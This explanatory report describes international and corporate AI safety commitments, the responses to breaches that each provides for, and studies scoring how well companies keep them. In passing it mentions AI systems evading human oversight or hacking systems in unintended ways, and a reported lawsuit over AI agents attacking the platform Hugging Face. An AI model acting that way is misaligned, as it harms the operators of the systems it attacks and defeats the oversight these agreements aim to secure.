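# How AI safety agreements respond to broken commitments

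## What are AI safety commitments, and what counts as breaking one?

An AI safety commitment is a stated promise by a company or a state to do or refrain from something for the sake of AI safety. For example, a company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or a state may promise to fund a testing institute or to agree on risk limits with other states. Most such promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The risks governments had in mind include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that evade human oversight.

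Governments began collecting these promises in 2023, and many of the people involved saw them as a stopgap until legislation arrived. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a bridge to government action. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed another round in May 2024 but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported that the signers of the newest American text, from September 2026, wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law.

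### Who promises what to whom

States have made promises to one another at a series of AI summits. The first was at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They resolved to identify the risks they shared and to build policies in response, each according to its own circumstances. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

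The second summit, held in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, produced two texts between states: a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and a longer statement by the ministers of 27 countries and the EU. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints both. China is on neither list. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration again, this time a much broader one about access to AI and its benefits. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives 91.

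One agreement between states is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty calls on states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers more than frontier models.

Companies have also made promises at these summits. On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company will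 assess severe risks and what it will do when they pass a threshold. The companies also agreed that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

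Companies promised much less in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. These are safety commitments only in a loose sense. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

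Companies made two further sets of promises to the United States government alone, so these are not multilateral. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House, among other things, to test their models' security before release and to share information about risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September. Another joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

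The second American set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page text signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, although both companies had signed the first set in 2023.

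| Date | Agreement | Who promised | To whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 7 companies, later 16 | US government | Voluntary |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, later also New Zealand | One another | Voluntary |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | One another | Voluntary |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later more | UK and South Korean governments | Voluntary |
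| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | One another | Voluntary |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature) | 20 countries and the EU so far | One another | Binding, but not yet in force |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 or 91 countries and organisations | One another | Voluntary |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Frontier AI companies and Indian developers | Indian government, at an international summit | Voluntary |
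| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 companies | US government | Voluntary |

### Binding and voluntary commitments

A binding commitment creates a legal duty and a voluntary one does not, but in practice binding commitments can work somewhat like voluntary ones, and vice versa.

Breaking a voluntary promise can have consequences under other laws. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive trade practices. If a company publicly commits to something and then does otherwise, the FTC can treat the promise as a deception. Mehta knew of no other enforcement mechanism of comparable weight for the September accord. The FTC can choose whether to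 use this power, which probably works best against definite promises, since it is hard to deceive anyone about an aspiration.

The Council of Europe (2026) calls the treaty the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it is not yet in force, so it binds nobody. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The register in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so none of the three required member states has ratified yet.

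How the convention applies to AI companies would also vary by party. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to private actors. Ukraine has said only that it will take "other appropriate measures" towards them. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that national defence is exempt.

### Five kinds of breach

A breach is conduct that falls short of what a commitment says. Where the signatory disputes the charge, or nobody has ruled on it, the accurate term is "alleged breach", and since the voluntary texts appoint no judge, most of the breaches in this field are alleged ones. They come in five kinds:

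- A missed deadline: a company that promised a safety framework before the summit in France has published none when the summit opens.
- A missing disclosure: a company releases a model without the promised account of its capabilities, limits and safety tests (a model card, in the industry's term), which is what critics accused Google of doing with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.
- A promise rewritten before it binds: a company loosens a threshold in its safety framework just before it finishes a model that would have crossed the old one.
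- Conduct contrary to a promise: a company releases a model although its own tests put the risk above the level at which it had promised to hold back.
- A state's violation of a treaty: a government runs AI systems without the risk assessments that a treaty in force obliges it to carry out.

Anyone can check whether a company missed a deadline, and a missing document is nearly as easy to spot. Showing that a company's conduct broke a promise is much harder, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

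Rewriting a commitment is harder to classify as a breach. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a company's approach "may evolve", provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons. A company that drops a safeguard without saying so has therefore broken the commitments, but if it publishes an explanation, it has arguably kept them. Rewriting still belongs on the list because it can affect people who relied on the safeguard in the same way as an open breach. Whether a particular rewrite counts as a breach has to be argued case by case.

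No state can yet violate the AI convention, because too few states have ratified it for it to enter into force. So the evidence on how states react to treaty violations has to come from older treaties on other subjects.

### Why vague wording makes a breach disputable

Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury committee that reviews foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he examines the September accord, whose central sentence says that the signers "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin writes that government lawyers would strike both words from an agreement because they are unfalsifiable. The accord uses "will" only where the companies commit to meet regularly and work on standards.

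But Business Standard's *US AI accord*, describing the same page, reported that the companies "have committed to working with" an outside auditor. A signer that never hires an auditor has broken a commitment on that reading, whereas on Martin's reading it has failed to do what it believes companies ought to do, which is embarrassing but not a breach.

In Seoul, too, the publicity described a firmer commitment than the text did. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that nations had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had signed a plan to work with companies and researchers on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. If no proposals appeared, a critic could cite the press release as evidence of a broken promise, and a minister could reply that the signed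 statement had set only an ambition.

The companies' Seoul promises are similarly qualified. AGORA's copy uses "as appropriate" four times, including for testing during training and for the use of outside evaluations. The companies promise the public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. More important, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and assesses for itself whether a model stays below them. The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, but doesn't specify who should do so. An outsider who alleges that a company broke its most serious promise, to hold back a model, has to contest the company's own risk estimate.

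Some commitments also use undefined terms. According to Nautilus, AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the September accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. The Council of Europe convention is legally binding, but the R Street Institute expects its parties to interpret "safety" and "security" differently, even with an official explanatory report to guide them.

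Still, there is a reasonable case for loose wording. Testing methods for frontier models are new, and a precise rule written in 2024 might have required the wrong test by 2026. In the UK government's press release, Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the Seoul commitments for refining approaches alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, praised them for offering flexibility as the field changes. Loose wording probably also made it easier for 16 companies from four regions to sign the same commitments. But this argument supports flexible methods better than it supports "should" in place of "will", because a company can firmly promise to have an outside evaluation and leave the choice of method open.

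### A scale of responses

A response is what governments, treaty bodies or other signatories do about a breach. Journalists and campaigners often expose breaches, and their criticism may provoke a response, but it is not itself a response. Responses fall roughly into six steps, from mildest to most severe. Suppose a company has released a model without the safety report it promised.

1. Silence. No government or fellow signatory mentions it.
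2. Acknowledgement. A minister notes the missing report, or criticises the company for it, and leaves it there.
3. Demand for correction. The government asks the company to publish the report by a given date.
4. Closer monitoring. Officials require regular progress reports, or send evaluators to examine the next model.
5. Loss of a benefit. The company forfeits something it had as a signatory in good standing, such as a government contract.
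6. Penalty. A regulator or court imposes a fine or another sanction.

An acknowledgement-only response stops at the second step. It notes or criticises the breach without requiring a correction or imposing a penalty. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term in law or treaty research. The scale is also just a way to sort responses. None of the agreements in the table contains it, and a government may skip steps or take two at once. Later steps are not always harsher for the company either, since public criticism from a large customer could well hurt more than a small fine.

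The accused company's reply is separate from the response to the breach. The company may deny the breach, admit it or correct it, and each of these replies can occur with any step on the response scale. If the company in the example publishes its report a week after a newspaper notices the gap, while every government stays quiet, the reply is correction and the response is silence. If a minister criticises the company before the report appears, the response is still acknowledgement-only, which is mild but may have worked. Judging whether it worked requires knowing whether the criticism caused the correction or the report was coming anyway, and the order of events alone rarely shows which.

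## What do the agreements say should happen after a breach?

The promises that companies made in Seoul and at the White House contain no provision for a breach. They don't name anyone to judge one, set a penalty, or describe how a signatory could be removed from the list. Any penalty for a broken promise comes from a separate law, such as a consumer-protection statute or the EU's AI Act. These laws cover only some of what the companies promised, and most are so new that their effect is hard to judge.

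### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies accepted a text with eight numbered commitments, which AGORA reprints in full. Five are about managing risk, one about accountability inside the company, and two about transparency.

Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under commitment II, each company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models are to crossing them. Under commitment III, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

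Commitment IV is the most serious. Suppose a company's threshold is that a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and it finds in testing that a new model does. The company would add safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse such requests, and then estimate the remaining risk. If it judges that risk to be below the threshold, it may go ahead. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Because the promise covers development, it also applies to models that a company trains and uses only internally.

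The text uses the word "breached" only for thresholds. It sets out what a company should do if its model turns out to be too dangerous, but not what should happen if the company fails to do it. A company that wants to release the model can also avoid openly breaking the agreement by judging its safeguards good enough, since it estimates the remaining risk itself, or by raising the threshold and publishing its reasons.

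Commitment V is to keep investing in better ways of carrying out the first four. Commitment VI comes closest to enforcement, since companies promise to adhere to the first five and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so. But these arrangements are all internal. An employee might answer to a safety committee, and the committee to the board, but the company doesn't answer to anyone outside.

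Under Commitment VII, the transparency duty, companies publish how they are carrying out the earlier commitments, apart from anything covered by the exceptions for added risk and commercial secrets. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, "as appropriate". The UK and South Korea brokered the commitments, but none of the original 16 signatories has its headquarters in the UK, and only Naver and Samsung have theirs in South Korea. For most signatories, then, neither government is a named recipient. A company could treat the UK as a trusted actor, but it doesn't have to.

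Under commitment VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks. A company can therefore meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders are involved.

An outside researcher who believes that a company released a model above its threshold has no designated place to take the complaint. The researcher can write to the company, a journalist or a government. The text doesn't require any of them to investigate, and it doesn't require the company to answer. The commitments don't call for any step on the response scale, so every step, from silence to a penalty, is compatible with them.

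The commitments still create documents that outsiders can use to respond to a breach. Critics can quote a published threshold, and a published change to a threshold shows when the company moved it. The wording is also firmer than that of several later agreements, since the companies "undertake" to do or "will" do most of these things. This helps someone accuse a company of a breach, but the commitments don't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the accusation is right.

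### The 2023 White House commitments, the G7 code and New Delhi

The eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 are more specific in places. In *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for companies that joined in September 2023, signatories promise to publish a report with every significant new model in scope. The report must cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies also promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses and to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. A missing report or reward scheme is easy to spot, but the text has no clause on what should happen when a company breaks a promise.

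The two versions of the reporting promise also cover different models. The July version, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applies only to models more powerful overall than the "current" industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September version applies to any model more powerful than the same company's previous best. If a company releases its best model yet without a report while a rival already sells a better one, it has broken the September promise, but a July signatory could argue that its model never passed the frontier and so needed no report. Critics could answer that "current" meant July 2023, a frontier almost any later flagship would beat, but nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

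Companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company accused of a breach today could argue that a state law or the EU's AI Act now covers those issues and that its promise has lapsed. A law that replaces the promise would probably impose a similar duty, which weakens this argument, but the company could still use it to dispute the accusation.

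Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the Biden administration recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump overrode that order after taking office, which removed a measure meant to back up the commitments but left their wording unchanged.

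The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, published in October 2023 by the G7, a group of seven large democracies, contains no penalty for an organisation that ignores it. The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting personal data. It calls on organisations to follow these actions while governments work out more lasting rules, and countries may apply it in different ways. Ignoring an action breaks a commitment only if the organisation had agreed to follow the code. The G7 governments said they would develop monitoring tools with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that now collects voluntary reports under the code.

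The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 leave even less to enforce, since they concern safety only loosely. According to MeriTalk, the declaration that states issued at the same summit stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", a notable change of tone from the safety-focused Bletchley Declaration. Because those states have endorsed letting industry lead, the summit process is less likely to produce a strong response when a company breaks its promise.

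### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence describes four layers of oversight, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any issues. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and ensures the company fixes what they find.

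Under the accord, if an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring missed a model's hacking attempts, the board committee should make sure the problem is fixed. But the accord doesn't say what should happen if the company never hires the auditor or the committee ignores the report. The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* found no stated consequence for a company that ignores the agreement. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney quoted in Nautilus, made the same criticism and added that companies can define safety on their own terms.

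The accord's central sentence says only what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, but its last sentence is firmer. It calls the controls and audits critical and adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires them. This weakens the argument that the signatories only expressed a belief about what companies ought to do, though a company's lawyer could still point to the word "should". Some signatories have also publicly described the accord as a commitment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to" controls and multiple layers of audits. After that post, it would be awkward for him to claim that he had promised nothing.

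Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations offers a useful standard for judging the accord, taken from the law governing his former committee, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Any agreement CFIUS makes with a company to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin concludes that the accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create those conditions.

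An agreement is effective if keeping it would reduce the risk. The four layers could reduce it, since an outside auditor may notice what a company's own staff missed. But Business Standard notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so a company could satisfy the wording with a shallow audit. Martin's larger complaint is that the text doesn't change the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities.

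Outsiders can find out fairly easily whether a company has appointed an auditor and formed a board committee. But they can't tell whether its controls are "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

The auditor and the internal teams report to the company's own board. The signatories also "will meet regularly" with one another to set standards, but no government office receives regular reports. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News. His change would probably do more than any other single edit, because it would inform an agency able to act on a breach.

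The accord is not enforceable. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Sanger, said the companies would be "policing each other". Companies that compete for the same customers have a motive to expose one another's failures, but the accord gives them no right to inspect a rival and no way to penalize one that breaks its commitments.

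Sanger also reports a promise to bring outside experts into the companies' development work who could raise the alarm if something went wrong, which would be an advance on 2023. However, the accord's wording on outside scrutiny, as The Tribune quotes it, mentions only an independent external auditor or evaluator. Several companies had made separate promises about embedded evaluators earlier that month. If one of them kept its evaluators out, it would be breaking its own promise more clearly than the accord.

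### The case for the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, takes a more favourable view. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though he says it leaves questions open. He values its flexibility and points out that the FTC could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

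Congress has not agreed on a frontier AI law, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes one, so the realistic alternative to a loose accord in September 2026 may have been no accord. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". A company that builds an audit team because of a voluntary promise will find it cheaper to comply with a binding rule later, and may resist the rule less.

But the two advantages Londono sees conflict, because a flexible promise is hard to treat as a deception. The argument works best for the auditor and the board committee, which a company either has or doesn't, and badly for "robust" controls, because a company can defend almost any arrangement as robust.

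David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued instead that existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates replied, according to The News, that those laws apply only after the damage. Both points seem partly right. The prospect of a lawsuit after an accident makes companies more careful beforehand, but it deters them least from the rare, enormous harms that the promises address, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

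### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more voluntary agreements followed before the end of 2026. The first was the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the French presidency announced on 9 November. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when they go badly wrong.

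The promise to shut systems down is unusual because it concerns what a company does during an emergency, and it would be fairly easy to judge afterwards whether the company had kept it. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gives neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The declaration stresses that governments need to develop legal frameworks, including ones that protect citizens if large-scale damage occurs, so the signatories appear to accept part of his point.

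The Dumfries House Principles came in early December, after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories to the ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. Such a foundation can publicise a breach but has no legal power over a company.

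### Deception law in the United States

The FTC can act against deceptive promises under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, so it doesn't need an AI statute. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. For example, the FTC could bring a case against a company that advertises that an independent auditor examines its models when no auditor exists.

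The FTC may find materiality harder to prove. A company could argue that people don't choose a chatbot because of its maker's promise about biological weapons. The FTC would have a better case with promises about security or about models that hack other systems, since business customers who connect a model to their own computers care about those.

The FTC typically responds to a first violation of Section 5 by obtaining an order rather than a fine. The order requires the company to stop the deception and, in many cases, to submit to outside assessments for years. Large civil penalties come when the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 privacy order. A broken AI promise would probably lead first to a demand for correction and closer monitoring, with a penalty only if the company then broke the order. This process is slow, but an order would turn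 a vague voluntary promise into a specific legal duty.

The FTC also has to choose to act. Duball observed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, naming only the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. One remark to reporters is weak evidence about policy, and an FTC official confirmed the next day that the agency was investigating several AI companies.

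Investors and other private plaintiffs can also sue. A company that sells shares to the public can face claims under securities law if it misleads investors about its safety practices. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, though the warning concerned harm from its chatbots, not broken promises. Such lawsuits can make a breach expensive even if no government or fellow signatory responds.

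### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, is the closest American law to the Seoul commitments. It requires large developers, defined by the computing power used in training and by annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

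The California law fills a gap in the Seoul text. A company that ignores its published framework breaks a voluntary promise under the Seoul text and a legal duty under California law. But the company still writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. However, a violation could bring bad publicity, and several violations could bring several penalties.

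California's frontier law has already come up in court, though not in a case brought by the attorney general. A legal nonprofit and a law firm sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face. According to Duball, the suit rests on a state computer-fraud statute and cites the frontier law to counter the defence that the agents acted on their own. The case is therefore about damage rather than a broken promise. The News reports that in the same month California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards. That law would address a gap in the accord, which does not specify what a proper audit involves.

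New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman named Illinois, California and New York among the states where most American action on AI takes place, at a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). The state measures she meant range from model safety to chatbots for children, so many have no bearing on the promises discussed here.

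These laws may not last. The same panel discussed a draft bill by two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, that would displace state law only on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, the area where state law imposes consequences for breaking a safety framework. If the bill passed, those consequences would become heavier or lighter depending on the strength of the bill's federal duties.

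### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has the largest stated penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently violates these duties. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

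The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model for evaluation. This helps with the evidence problem in the voluntary agreements, where the company holds the facts about a breach and nobody can demand them. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a right to lodge a complaint, so an office receives at least some complaints.

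Companies may sign the voluntary code of practice to show how they meet the Act's duties. *The Week in AI Governance*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral were among those that signed or committed to sign. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The post argues that the code considerably strengthens the companies' commitments because it adds an enforcement mechanism.

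The European Commission can fine a company for violating the EU AI Act, but not for breaking the code of practice alone. Following the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, so a signatory that departs from it must show compliance by other means. Meta must already do this, because it refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act. The Commission must also take promises made under the code into account when it sets a fine. If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. None of the American agreements has a similar way to make a voluntary promise binding.

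The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, and its record under another digital law suggests that the first could take a long time. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A first few months without fines would therefore be little evidence of how strict the Commission intends to be. In the meantime, the Act still applies to anyone who sells into the European market. Lee Tiedrich, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that compliance is "not really negotiable" for those companies.

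### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention creates duties for states and follows up on them through reports and discussion. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of member governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports cover what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The Conference can identify problems, recommend how to interpret the convention, and help parties settle disputes amicably. If two parties disagree about whether one of them has violated the convention, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

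On the response scale, the convention's procedure can go as far as acknowledgement and a recommendation to correct the problem, and regular reporting provides mild monitoring. The Conference cannot fine a state, and the convention doesn't create a court or let a private person bring a complaint against a government to the Conference.

Stronger responses would have to come from within each country. Every party must set up an independent body to oversee compliance and give people whose human rights an AI system has violated an effective way to complain to the authorities. An oversight body with its own budget and legal powers could do far more about a violation than the Conference could. If a country's body is weak, the international report would be the main check.

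None of this has begun, because the convention is not yet in force and no party owes a report.

The table sets out who monitors each instrument, what it provides for a breach, and how far anyone has used it.

| Instrument | Who monitors | Stated consequence of a breach | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | The companies themselves | None | No procedure to use |
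| White House commitments (2023) | The companies themselves | None | No procedure to use |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | OECD, through voluntary reports | None | No penalty to use |
| New Delhi company commitments (2026) | The companies, by publishing usage statistics | None announced | No announced penalty to use |
| White House accord (2026) | Auditors and board committees that each company chooses | None, beyond fixing issues internally | No procedure to use |
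| Paris Call (2026) | Some independent testers | None announced | Open for signature since November 2026 |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | FTC | Order to stop the deception; civil penalties for breaking the order | Investigation of several AI companies confirmed in September 2026 |
| California frontier AI law | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation | Cited in a private suit against OpenAI |
| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
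| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Conference of the Parties and national bodies | Recommendations and negotiation; remedies under national law | Not in force |

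## How well do companies keep their commitments?

The voluntary agreements don't appoint anyone to check on the signatories, so academics and nonprofit groups have done it, mostly using what the companies publish. They found public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Of the 20 companies that promised a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, 12 had published one by December 2025. It is hard to tell how many of the remaining cases are breaches, because most of the promises didn't require companies to show what they had done.

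### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The eight commitments are too broad for a simple yes or no, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got 1 on an indicator if documents it had released by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if they didn't. Leaks and press reports didn't count.

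Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The commitment to protect model weights shows how the scoring works. Under the White House text, companies should keep weights in a secure environment, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and limit access to staff who need it for their jobs. Each measure counted as one indicator. Anthropic had published evidence of the secure environment and the insider programme but not of the access limits, so it scored two out of three, or 67 per cent. Google had documented only the access limits and scored 33 per cent. Meta had documented none and scored zero.

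Companies scored an average of 17 per cent on weight security, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Either way, weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments.

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it satisfied. OpenAI came first with 25 of them (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off. The mean score was 53 per cent.

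That mean is probably a little too high. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies make no models that produce either and got full marks anyway. Excluding those marks would lower the overall mean by about three percentage points. All 16 companies also got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they already have a commercial reason to do. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

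### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues note that a zero means they found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could therefore fully keep its promise to protect its model weights and still score zero because it didn't disclose how. It might have a good reason not to, since a detailed account of its security could help a thief. Some zeros went to companies that largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

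For most indicators, a low score shows only that the company hasn't demonstrated compliance. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't justify even the term "alleged breach".

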